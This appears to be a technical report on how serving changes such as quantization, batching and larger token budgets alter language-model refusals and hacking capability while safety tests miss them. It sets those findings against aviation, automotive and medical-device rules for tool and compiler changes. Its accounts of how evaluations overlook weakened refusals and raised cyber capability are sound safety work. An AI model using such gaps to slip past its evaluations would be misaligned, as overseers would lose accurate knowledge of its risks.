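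Scoring explains another part of the gap. If only 17 in 63 of Vitale's flips were genuine, as in Kadadekar's review, the 124 flips would shrink to about 33, or 6.4% of the prompts. This is only an illustration, because Vitale used a different scorer and had people label 516 safety answers. Together, a sixfold effect from the kind of change and a roughly fourfold effect from scoring would still explain only about a 22-fold difference.

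Model size can't easily explain the rest. Vitale's models were larger than most of Kadadekar's, so if larger models were steadier, DriftBench should have found fewer flips. A more likely explanation is how firmly the model refused. In the migration, 59 of the 520 prompts went from unsafe to safe, so the old system must have answered at least 11% of the prompts unsafely. A model that answers so many prompts unsafely is probably almost as likely to refuse as to comply on many prompts.

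Vitale's 24% is therefore a poor estimate of the general effect of 8-bit serving. The migration changed the chip and the number format together, on one model, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. When he changed only the format on an H100, 3% of results flipped, close to Rane's figure. The contrast between safety and code in DriftBench may also be less sharp than it looks, because Rane found that the 8-bit formats flipped 2.6% to 4.9% of programming results. If a model passes or fails nearly all the problems in a benchmark, few results are close enough to the pass/fail boundary to flip.

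Rane also tested several features that speed up serving and, in exact arithmetic, should not change the answer. For example, prefix caching reuses stored results when several prompts begin with the same text, and speculative decoding has a small model or a simple rule propose several tokens for the main model to check. With standard kernels, seven such changes each flipped between 1.47% and 1.78% of grades, no more than reordering the requests did. With batch-invariant kernels, all seven reproduced the original text on every question, so a developer using these kernels can check such an upgrade by comparing texts. However, Rane tested only one model, one version of vLLM and one consumer GPU, and a different version might fall back on other kernels.

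### Weaker refusals behind stable quality

Developers often check a quantized model for quality first and run safety tests only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this shortcut works, using 51 combinations of model and number format across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Each combination underwent the same text quality tests and the same safety tests, which covered refusals, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

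In nine combinations, which Kadadekar calls "hidden-danger" cases, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B with a 4-bit method called GPTQ. Its score for similarity to reference texts rose by 8.49 points, while its refusal rate fell by 68.18 points. A team that checked only quality would probably have approved it.

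The table groups the results by format. Formats whose names begin with Q belong to the GGUF family, which is common on personal computers. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for rounding weights to 4 bits. "Rejected" counts the combinations that failed Kadadekar's full safety check, including some whose quality had also collapsed. The last column uses labels from an AI judge, which give somewhat smaller losses than the figures above.

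| Format | Nominal bits | Models tested | Hidden-danger | Rejected | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

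The number of bits is a poor guide to the risk. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in roughly 4 bits, but the largest change in refusals was under 3 points with Q4_K_M and over 50 with each of the others. A configuration record that lists only "4-bit" would omit the quantization method, which mattered most here.

The small changes at 8 bits are compatible with DriftBench's results because the two experiments measured different things. Kadadekar reports the net change in refusals, which was at most 2.60 points. The net change in Vitale's migration was also small, at 1.15 points, although nearly a quarter of the labels had flipped. Kadadekar's 8-bit versions refused about as often as the originals, but they may not have refused the same prompts.

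An AI judge graded the answers, so Kadadekar had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them. The two judges agreed on 89.9%, and the relabelling did not change the classification of any hidden-danger case. No person checked the labels in the same way.

Kadadekar also looked for a warning sign that takes less work to measure. Measuring the models' internal activations helped little, because the pattern associated with refusing remained almost unchanged in the quantized models, even in those that had largely stopped refusing. Changes in the wording of refusals worked better. As refusal rates fell, the remaining refusals tended to be longer and to open in more varied ways. A score built from four such features flagged all nine hidden-danger cases and one borderline case, and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. But Kadadekar chose the score's weights and cutoffs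 using the same 51 combinations, so another developer would have to recalibrate it.

### Repairing refusals while quantizing

Since quantization involves choosing how to round, a developer can take refusals into account in that choice. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q-realign* for models that had lost some of their refusals during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use.

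Their method starts with the original model, before fine-tuning. In each layer, they fit a simple boundary that separates the activations produced by harmful prompts from those produced by benign ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model to 8 bits and adjust the rounding with two aims. For benign prompts, the rounded layer should give nearly the same output as before. For harmful prompts, they add a penalty

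log(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

where *d* measures how far the activations lie on the harmful side of the boundary. The penalty shrinks as *d* grows, so the adjustment pushes harmful prompts away from benign ones and makes a refusal more likely.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning it on data in which 0% to 20% of the examples were harmful. On average, 37.34% of its answers to harmful prompts were harmful before the repair and 7.64% afterwards. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 47.88% to 47.19%. The repair took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

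The damage in this experiment came from fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence that the method would restore the refusals lost in Kadadekar's 4-bit models. The repair deliberately changes the model's refusals, so even if it succeeded, the developer could no longer rely on the baseline's refusal results and would have to check that the model had not also started refusing harmless requests.

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, after ordinary refusal training. They add small random disturbances to the weights, measure how much the model's safety suffers, and adjust the weights so that refusals survive such disturbances better. They focus on the layers where noise or quantization does the most damage. Because this changes the weights, the developer would do it before the main safety evaluation, hoping that later changes to the serving stack would matter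 less.

### From small open models to frontier models

None of these experiments tested a closed frontier model, and most used models that a single graphics card can run. Kadadekar warns against applying the batching results to very large models, to clusters that split a model over many chips, or to random sampling. Rane points out that larger models should be steadier on easy questions, where they favor one answer more clearly, but that they write longer answers to hard questions, which gives differences more chances to appear.

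*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) reports that developers who release the largest recent open models with 4-bit weights protect a set of sensitive components from the coarse rounding, and that some report training the model with the rounding already in place. If the developer evaluates that 4-bit version, the baseline already includes the rounding. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results are a better guide to what may happen when someone compresses a finished model.

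Large models do change measurably when their infrastructure changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that samples a hosted model's outputs and compares their distribution over time. In November 2025 the tool reported a change in nearly every check of DeepInfra's hosted version of Kimi K2, a far larger open model, but in none of the checks of the version hosted by its developer, Moonshot. In December it flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. These checks covered outputs in general, so they don't show that refusals changed.

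Simple arithmetic suggests that a firmly refusing model cannot behave like the one in Vitale's migration unless its overall refusal rate also falls. Suppose a share *u* of the baseline's answers to harmful prompts are unsafe. No more than *u* can flip from unsafe to safe. If the overall rate stays the same, an equal number flip the other way, so

flip rate ≤ 2u

On Anthropic's consumer site, 0.47% of Fable 5.1's answers to harmful requests in its standard test were not harmless. An infrastructure change could switch at most 0.94% of answers between harmless and not harmless without changing that figure. Through the API without a system prompt, 5.33% of answers were not harmless, so up to about 10.7% could switch without changing the total. Hidden switches are therefore a greater concern for services without a protective system prompt, and for harder prompts on which a model often fails.

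This limit applies only when the net change is zero. A quantization method that sharply reduced refusals, as GPTQ did for Llama 3.2 1B, could do so from any starting point. The results from small models show that such failures happen and that quality tests can miss them. The exact rates are weak evidence about a frontier model, so its developer needs to measure that model directly.

### Changes that raise dangerous capabilities

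A serving change can also make the model better at harmful work, even if it still refuses the same requests. The main evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI usually gives a model a task, a set of tools and a token budget, which limits how much it can read and write in total. If the budget runs out, the attempt counts as a failure.

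In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that such limits had begun to hide what recent models could do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log<sub>2</sub>(tokens)

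Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, and notes that a shift of this size could cross a threshold in a risk assessment. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points.

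The result can also be expressed as a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses 80% reliability. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI puts the longest task in this suite at 12 hours.

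With a fixed token budget, models fail the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task grew almost in proportion to the time a person would take, both on its own hacking tasks and on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One AISI test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

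*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with unusually large token budgets to see how general the effect is. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Scores on a difficult mathematics benchmark rose by an average of 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens. But on a medical benchmark and a demanding software benchmark, budgets above the usual level added only about 0.3 points. AISI also notes that METR's results point to weaker gains on some software tasks.

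These curves can't fall, because McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved once any submission is correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks where they tried it. The stricter count may be more realistic for a medical question, since a user may not know which answer to trust. The generous count is reasonable for a hacking task, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

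Several ordinary product changes have the same effect as a larger test budget. A developer may raise the default reasoning effort or let an agent work longer before it has to stop. The developer may also extend the context, which is the amount of text the model can read at once, or add compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction in their main tests so that models could work past their normal context limits. They did not measure its contribution separately, but without compaction or a very long context, a model could make little use of tens of millions of tokens in a single attempt.

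Faster serving can raise capability too. In Rane's experiment, 8-bit weights made the model generate text about 1.77 times as fast, although other jobs were sharing the GPU. For a user with a fixed amount of time, that is like having a budget 1.77 times as large. By AISI's illustrative figures, this would add between four and five points, provided the coarser rounding did not make the model worse at the task.

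Lower prices and higher usage limits allow more parallel attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of at least one success. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model works step by step in a computer environment, as it would in a long cyberattack. For such tasks, spending the same number of tokens on one long attempt may work better.

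New tools can help a model by showing it whether its work is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, models gained 25.2 points when they were told after each attempt whether their answer was right, compared with 9.3 points when they could resubmit answers without being told. A tool that runs code can provide similar feedback on a program or an exploit, and AISI finds that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. McFadyen and colleagues kept each benchmark's tools fixed, so their results do not measure the effect of adding a tool.

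Most of the models in these tests date from April 2025 to April 2026, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so the gain is probably larger for the models now in service, at least for hacking. None of the seven benchmarks measured help with biological or chemical weapons, where a laboratory experiment may take days to show whether a step has worked.

### Why a refusal test misses these gains

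A typical refusal test sends a model one harmful request and grades the reply. If a developer raises an agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and changes nothing else, the model computes its first reply as before, and with greedy sampling and batch-invariant kernels the text is identical. The flip rate on the refusal test is therefore zero, however many prompts it contains, even though the model may now complete much longer attacks.

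The model may also be right to accept the request, as when a programmer asks Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. A larger budget makes it better at finding flaws for both honest users and attackers, but a test that counts refusals doesn't measure that improvement.

Developers use the capability result to decide how strong the safeguards must be. If a model rarely completes an attack, light monitoring may be enough. If the success rate then rises from 5% to 30%, the same refusals and filters may no longer be adequate, even though they work as well as they did in the original test.

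A larger token budget invalidates the old capability score if the score was still rising when the original test stopped. In that case the result is only a lower bound, and the developer has no grounds for applying it to a service that allows more tokens. If the score had levelled off well before the limit, extra tokens of the same kind should add little. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that further computation no longer lets the model complete new tasks.

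Such a test can be cheap to repeat. In the work with Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, so a developer could afford to repeat the runs whenever it raised an agent's limits.

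## How aviation and car makers treat a changed compiler or tool

Aircraft makers have long had to decide how a new compiler or test tool affects the evidence behind an approved product. Most follow DO-178C, an aircraft software standard that the US industry body RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued an equivalent standard as ED-12C. Developers classify software by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Level A is for catastrophic effects, level B for hazardous, level C for major and level D for minor. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D.

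The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its safety rules. The FAA's circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), requires a company that chooses DO-178C to follow every part that applies.

### When a tool needs qualification

Developers use many tools, including compilers, code checkers and programs that run tests. They don't have to prove that all of these are reliable. Tool qualification, which means gathering evidence that a tool can be trusted, becomes necessary when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. In the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), known as Order 8110.49, the agency turned this rule into three questions:

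- Could the tool put an error into the aircraft software, or miss one that is already there?
- Will its output go unchecked by any other verification activity?
- Is the developer using that output to meet or replace one of the standard's objectives?

If the answer to all three is yes, the developer should qualify the tool. For example, a program that runs tests and labels each one a pass or a fail needs qualification if its labels are the only evidence that the software passed, but not if an engineer compares every result with the expected one.

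Under this rule, an AI developer would have to qualify an automatic grader if it accepts the grader's labels without checking them. Most of the safety flips that Kadadekar checked by hand in his batching experiment were errors by an automatic grader.

The amount of evidence required depends partly on what the tool could do wrong. *What is DO-178C?*, published by the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, summarises three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft software and could therefore introduce an error. Criterion 3 covers tools that can only fail to detect an error, such as a program that checks code against a style standard. Criterion 2 also covers tools that can miss errors, but whose results the developer uses to skip other work. AdaCore's example is a code analyser that checks for recursion (functions that call themselves). If the analyser finds none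 and the developer therefore removes the protection against running out of stack memory, a mistake by the analyser affects more than the code review it was meant to automate.

Each criterion combines with the software level to give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1: could insert an error | Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | Criterion 3: could only miss an error |
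|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA explained in 2003 why tools that can insert errors need more evidence than tools that only check for them. A faulty code generator can put an error directly into the aircraft, while a faulty checker does harm only if some other process has already introduced one.

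A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the work for each level. The work for TQL-1 to TQL-4 is roughly equivalent to certifying software at levels A to D, while TQL-5 requires much less. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that a user can qualify a TQL-5 tool without any development records from its supplier, by showing that the tool does what the user needs where it will run. Qualification applies only to one aircraft system, so the next project has to justify the tool's use again.

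Only deterministic tools can qualify, but the FAA allowed two definitions of "deterministic". For most tools, the output may vary as long as the developer can show that every possible variation is correct. Under the stricter definition, which applies to tools that affect the final executable program, the same input must always give the same output. An AI judge that words its explanations differently each time could in principle meet the looser definition, though showing that all its possible verdicts are correct would be very hard. Some AI compilers would fail the stricter one because they time several kernels during the build and keep the fastest, so two builds of the same code can differ.

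### Why compilers usually go unqualified

Aircraft software developers don't have to qualify a compiler separately, because they run their tests on the compiled program, and those tests may expose instructions the compiler mistranslated. If nobody checked the compiler's output, a compiler for level A software would need qualification at TQL-1, because its output goes directly into the aircraft.

DO-178C does not require a certified compiler, according to *FTP1052 Complier Clarifications* (2019), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. A compiler becomes acceptable once the developer has met all the verification objectives, but only for that product. Many companies have used GCC successfully for level A software. The paper responds to makers of unmanned aircraft who feared they would have to replace free compilers such as GCC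 with expensive certified ones. It suggests that the confusion comes from other standards, such as IEC 61508 for industrial safety systems, which highly recommends certified tools.

Pothon describes automatic code generators, which turn design models into source code, as the main and perhaps only tools that developers qualify under criterion 1. Qualifying one takes about as much effort as certifying the aircraft software itself. Developers make that effort because it lets them skip some checks on the generated code. They usually don't qualify compilers and do the checks instead.

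This argument holds only if the tests are thorough. In aviation, each test comes from a written requirement and has an expected result. Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of each decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

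Safety evaluations of language models provide weaker evidence about a compiler. A single prompt runs nearly all of the code that multiplies the matrices, so full coverage would be easy to reach but would provide little evidence about behaviour on other prompts. There is also no specification that gives the correct answer to every request. Individual kernels are closer to aircraft software, because engineers can check a kernel's result against the correct product of two matrices. Testing kernels this way would provide some of the evidence that a safety evaluation can't.

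### What a new compiler does to earlier tests

The developer has tested the compiled program and not the compiler, so the evidence applies only to one compiler version and one set of options. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's summary of DO-178C paragraph 4.4.2, changing either the version or the options can invalidate earlier tests and coverage analyses. For instance, with a stronger optimization turned on, the compiler may merge two branches or copy a short function into every place that uses it. The source code is the same, but the tests have never run the new instructions.

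Section 12.1 of the standard covers changes to existing software and its surroundings. If a different compiler or different options produce different object code (the processor's instructions), the developer should not reuse results obtained with the old object code. If the processor changes, the developer must repeat the tests of how hardware and software work together and the review of their compatibility. Combining the software with different programs also requires an assessment.

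If the new compiler produces exactly the same object code, the aircraft will run the program that the developer tested, and the old results still apply. Comparing the old and new object code is an easy first check. For an AI service, identical compiled kernels would give the same assurance about that layer, provided that the chip, routing and other settings had not changed.

Compilers sometimes add instructions that do not correspond to anything visible in the source code. Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9* gives the example of a check that an array index is within bounds, which adds a branch the programmer never wrote. For Level A software, the developer also has to find such code and verify that it is correct. The testing company Rapita Systems points out that structural coverage is not enough, because running an instruction does not prove that it does the right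 thing.

Libraries supplied with a compiler can also become part of the finished program. The forum advises that they then have to meet the same objectives as the rest of the aircraft software, even though another company wrote them. AI developers similarly use chip makers' kernel libraries, which become part of the serving stack.

Some changes alter only a configuration file, not the executable program. DO-178C calls such a file a parameter data item if it influences the software's behaviour and the developer manages it as a separate item. The file has the same software level as the software that reads it. A developer can verify it separately only if the requirements specify the permitted values and the developer has shown that the program handles them correctly. In AC 20-115D, the FAA tells companies that have no accepted process for configuration data to set one up under DO-178C. In an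 AI service, a token limit or temperature setting could fit this approach, since a developer can define and test its permitted range. A system prompt fits badly because nobody can list all the permitted texts and test the model with each.

### Change impact analysis

A developer that changes approved software carries out a change impact analysis, a documented study of what the change affects and which tests to repeat, rather than automatically starting again. AC 20-115D describes the procedure for software that the FAA approved under versions of the standard before DO-178C. Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers the analysis under that version. The developer first has to review the software's service history and plan how to resolve any known safety problems. It then identifies the changes, works out their effects, decides what verification the modified software needs and carries it out. It also summarises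 the analysis in documents for the regulator.

The FAA issued *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( )* (2017), or AC 00-69, on 21 July 2017, the same day as AC 20-115D. This short document lists what an analysis of a change should consider, including new tool versions, changed uses of a tool, processors and other hardware, configuration data and the development environment. For each item that applies, the developer describes the effect of the change and the work it requires. The FAA presents the list as complementary information and not as guidance, so it carries less weight than AC 20-115D. The FAA's website still lists AC 00-69 as active. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) attached almost the same list to its own version of AC 20-115D, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

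The list includes parts that the developer has not edited but that the change affects. Under the FAA's 2003 order, such a part might not need a new study of its internal coverage, but the developer should test its connections to other components and the functions that the change could disturb. Components that are neither changed nor affected keep their existing approval. Similarly, replacing an AI service's fallback model would invalidate tests of the whole product but not tests of the main model.

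A qualified tool needs a similar analysis when the tool or the computer it runs on changes. Under DO-330, as Pothon describes it, upgrading a workstation may require only a limited study. The tool's user shows that the supplier's test environment still represents the new workstation, then reviews its own checks of the tool. A new version of the tool calls for a study of which checks to repeat.

### Major and minor changes

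An impact analysis can also determine how closely the regulator examines a change. Chapter 11 of FAA Order 8110.49 (3 June 2003) explained how to use the analysis to classify software changes as major or minor. It replaced the FAA notice *Guidelines for the Oversight of Software Change Impact Analyses* (2000). For a minor change, the manufacturer had to document and verify its work, but needed no further FAA oversight once the agency agreed with the classification. For a major change, the FAA or an engineer acting on its behalf reviewed the plan, then checked that the manufacturer had documented the analysis and its results.

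The order listed ten kinds of analysis, covering matters such as timing, memory and the flow of data between components. One was an analysis of the development environment, for which the FAA's examples included new compiler versions and options. It also gave numbers that could indicate an adverse effect on safety:

- less than 5% of memory remains spare;
- less than 10% of the available processing time remains spare, or the margin has become unpredictable;
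- less than 5% of input or output capacity remains spare;
- the developer has to redo more than half of the coverage analysis of how components interact.

These were examples, not automatic limits. The FAA also ruled out classifying a change by the number of lines of code. A one-line edit to a safety monitor could be major, while a new value for a control gain (how strongly the system responds to an error) might be minor if it fell within a range the manufacturer had already tested and the FAA had approved.

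The chapter is no longer in force. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, took effect on 29 March 2018 without chapters 5 to 16 of the previous edition. The agency explained that the topics in those chapters were either covered by the two 2017 circulars or dropped. Both circulars deal with impact analysis, but neither contains the chapter's numerical examples or a test for telling major software changes from minor ones. The general US rules on changes to aircraft designs still distinguish between major and minor changes.

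Europe has kept a specific test for software changes. Under EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a page of its rules and guidance on design changes, a change to the executable code of level A or B software counts as major if a failure could have major or worse effects, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range the developer has already verified. A change to level C software must be deep to count as major, as when a company re-engineers the software for a new processor. Moving software between levels A, B and C also counts as major. The CAA's *Appendix A to GM 21.A.91 Examples of Major Changes per discipline* contains the same test for the UK.

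EASA's rule is easier to apply than the FAA's old one. If a new compiler alters the executable code of level A software, the change is major, even if the alteration looks harmless. The company's application must then estimate how likely it is that the company has overlooked a failure to comply, and how serious the consequences would be. EASA uses this estimate to decide how involved to be. The drawback is that harmless changes to critical software also go through the fuller process.

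The exception for parameters is useful for AI services too. If a developer has evaluated a model with up to 50 million tokens per task, a limit of 20 million is within the tested range, but 100 million is not. The developer would still need evidence from within the range, because testing a setting such as temperature only at its highest value doesn't show what happens at lower ones.

EASA's examples of major changes also include those that could let an attacker in, such as making an aircraft system listen on a new network port, if the company then has to reduce a risk to safety. The US Aerospace Industries Association's *Security CIA Report* (2022) found that the guidance on analysing security changes did not match the established processes for software and hardware. It recommends identifying the parts that will change and those that the change may affect, then classifying the change by its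 relative risk. Giving an AI agent access to a new network or tool raises a similar problem, because the connection may create a danger even if all existing functions work as before.

### A compiler upgrade in a flight control unit

Suppose a company makes a unit that calculates the position of an aircraft's elevators 100 times a second. The software is level A. The company wants to replace its compiler because the supplier has stopped fixing faults in the old version. It will not change the source code or the processor.

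The engineers first rebuild the approved program using the old compiler, linker, libraries and options listed in their configuration record, and confirm that the result matches the approved file. Otherwise, a difference they later blamed on the new compiler might come from an incomplete record.

They then build the same source with the new compiler and compare the new object code with the old. If the two were identical, the test results would still apply. But the new compiler has rearranged some arithmetic and copied several short functions into the places that call them, so the object code differs throughout.

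The impact analysis separates evidence about the source code from evidence about the compiled program. Reviews of the requirements, design and source code remain valid because the engineers have changed none of these. Test results for the compiled program are no longer valid because the compiler change altered nearly all of the object code, so the engineers plan to repeat every test that ran on the old version. If they had edited only one function, most of the object code would probably have stayed the same, and they could have repeated only the related tests.

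The first problem is timing, because each calculation has to finish within 10 milliseconds. The upgrade has increased the longest from 8.5 milliseconds to 9.2, which reduces the spare time from 15% to 8%, below the 10% in the FAA's old examples. The engineers turn off one optimization, which brings the longest calculation down to 8.7 milliseconds. Changing this setting produces yet another program, so they discard the results from the previous one.

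Next they run the tests based on the requirements. For one set of inputs, the correct elevator angle is 4.20 degrees, with a tolerance of 0.05. The old program gave 4.2001 and the new one gives 4.2003, so both pass. The engineers can use the written tolerance to show that this difference would not matter to the aircraft, but a language model's logits have no written tolerance.

The engineers measure structural coverage again and look for object code that does not correspond to the source. They find a new bounds check, confirm that it behaves correctly and record the result. Their coverage tool is qualified at TQL-5, but they have only used it on programs built with the old compiler, so they also analyse how the compiler change affects the tool and check it on a few programs whose coverage they know.

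Finally, they repeat the tests on the real control unit, because the software's timing has changed even though the processor is the same. Under EASA's criterion the change is major because the level A executable code is different. The company never qualifies the compiler itself. It summarises the analysis and results for the regulator, updates the configuration record and makes the new program its baseline.

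### Tool confidence in cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a safety standard adapted from IEC 61508. Part 8 of the 2018 edition has a clause on confidence in software tools. Engineers assess each use of a tool in two steps, starting with its tool impact (TI). A use is TI1 if there is a good argument that a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2.

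They then estimate the chance of preventing or detecting the tool's mistakes. Tool error detection, or TD, is TD1 if they have high confidence that they would do so, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings combine into a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: high confidence in detection | TD2: medium | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: cannot affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
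| TI2: could affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that the tool needs more evidence, so the name is slightly misleading. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the recommended methods depend on the product's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. At ASIL A or B, a company can rely mainly on successful past use of the tool or an assessment of how its supplier developed it. The standard gives more weight to testing the tool directly, or using one that the supplier developed to a safety standard, for TCL3 tools at ASIL C or D and TCL2 tools at ASIL D.

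If the same compiler upgrade is made for an electric steering unit, the compiler's impact is TI2 because it could introduce a dangerous error. If the company thoroughly tests the compiled program on the target hardware, it may be able to justify TD1, and then the compiler needs no qualification. If it tests less, detection falls to TD2 or TD3 and the company has to qualify the compiler, perhaps by compiling a large collection of programs with known results. A supplier may have already done this work, but the company still has to confirm that the evidence applies to its own version, settings and use. Confidence based on past use covers only the version that was used.

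The two industries reach a similar result for compilers, but ISO 26262 explicitly accounts for the quality of later checks. This helps when tests exist but are weak. For example, Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations all missed the top-k compiler bug of 2025. Under ISO 26262, the compiler would have been rated TI2 and probably TD3, which gives TCL3. Routine unit tests of the top-k operation could have improved the detection rating without changing the compiler. The scheme's weakness is that engineers have to judge their own ability to catch mistakes, and Anthropic might well have given itself a better rating before the bug appeared.

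### Whether the rules freeze old tools in place

Critics of such rules rightly argue that the cost of new evidence gives companies a reason to keep old tools, even when newer ones are better. Rapita Systems notes that a company can study the object code a compiler adds once, then reuse the analysis on later projects if it keeps the same compiler, options and language features. Military Embedded Systems' *Migrating safety-critical software in military and aerospace systems* warns that moving old software to a new platform can mean retesting and even recertifying it. A company may therefore keep an unsupported compiler, with its unfixed faults, and an ageing computer to run it.

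An old tool can be safer than a new version. Its users have had years to find its faults and learn to avoid them, while the new version may contain faults that nobody has found. At every qualification level, DO-330 requires users of qualified tools to examine known problems, and a long history gives them more to examine. The case for keeping the old tool is weaker if the supplier has stopped collecting fault reports.

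The rules also give companies ways to reduce the cost of changing tools. Compilers usually don't need to be qualified, so the main expense of upgrading one is retesting the product, and much of that can be automated. For qualified tools, DO-330 separates the supplier's work from the user's, so a user can assess a new workstation without repeating all of the supplier's work. Companies can also use a tool's service history as evidence. Code generators remain expensive to replace because so much of the evidence is about the tool itself.

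Keeping old tools is practical for an aircraft, whose flight control processor may stay the same for decades, but far less practical for an AI service. New chips need new kernels, security fixes can't wait for years, and a slow compiler raises the cost of every request. An AI developer that adopted the aviation rule would instead have to make retesting cheap, which is feasible for automated tests but not for expert panels. Medical-device makers also have to work with software that changes often. The US Food and Drug Administration treats a switch of compiler as an infrastructure change whose effect can range from small to significant, and it expects device makers to assess each case.

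## How medical device regulators decide, and what they approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to make that assessment in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). A 510(k) is a notification in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Most AI-enabled devices on the US market entered it through a 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The highest-risk devices need a fuller premarket approval and face a stricter rule on changes.

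A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a major change in a device's intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". It can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The FDA and manufacturers have sometimes read "major" and "significant" differently, so the agency issued its first guidance on them in 1997. Its nonbinding 2017 guidance gives its current reading for software.

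The manufacturer decides whether a change requires a new 510(k). If it decides that one isn't needed, it keeps a written record of its reasons, which an FDA investigator can ask to see. The agency may therefore learn of a wrong decision only after the change has reached patients.

### Four questions about a software change

The manufacturer first asks whether it intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example by reducing a known risk. If so, it will probably need a new 510(k). Otherwise, it works through four questions in order.

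The first question is whether the change only strengthens security. A manufacturer that encrypts a configuration file and adds a passcode for remote users can record the change and skip the remaining questions if its analysis finds no other effect on the device. Otherwise, it moves on to those questions.

The second question is whether the change only returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared. The FDA gives two examples in which a laboratory analyser mixed new records with old ones. In the first, the written requirements were correct but a programmer had made a coding error, so the manufacturer only has to document the repair. In the second, a badly worded requirement caused the fault. The repair involved rewriting the requirement and adding a database, so the manufacturer continues to the third question. By the same reasoning, an AI developer returns to its baseline if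 it removes a harmful instruction and restores the system prompt it had evaluated, but not if it writes a better prompt.

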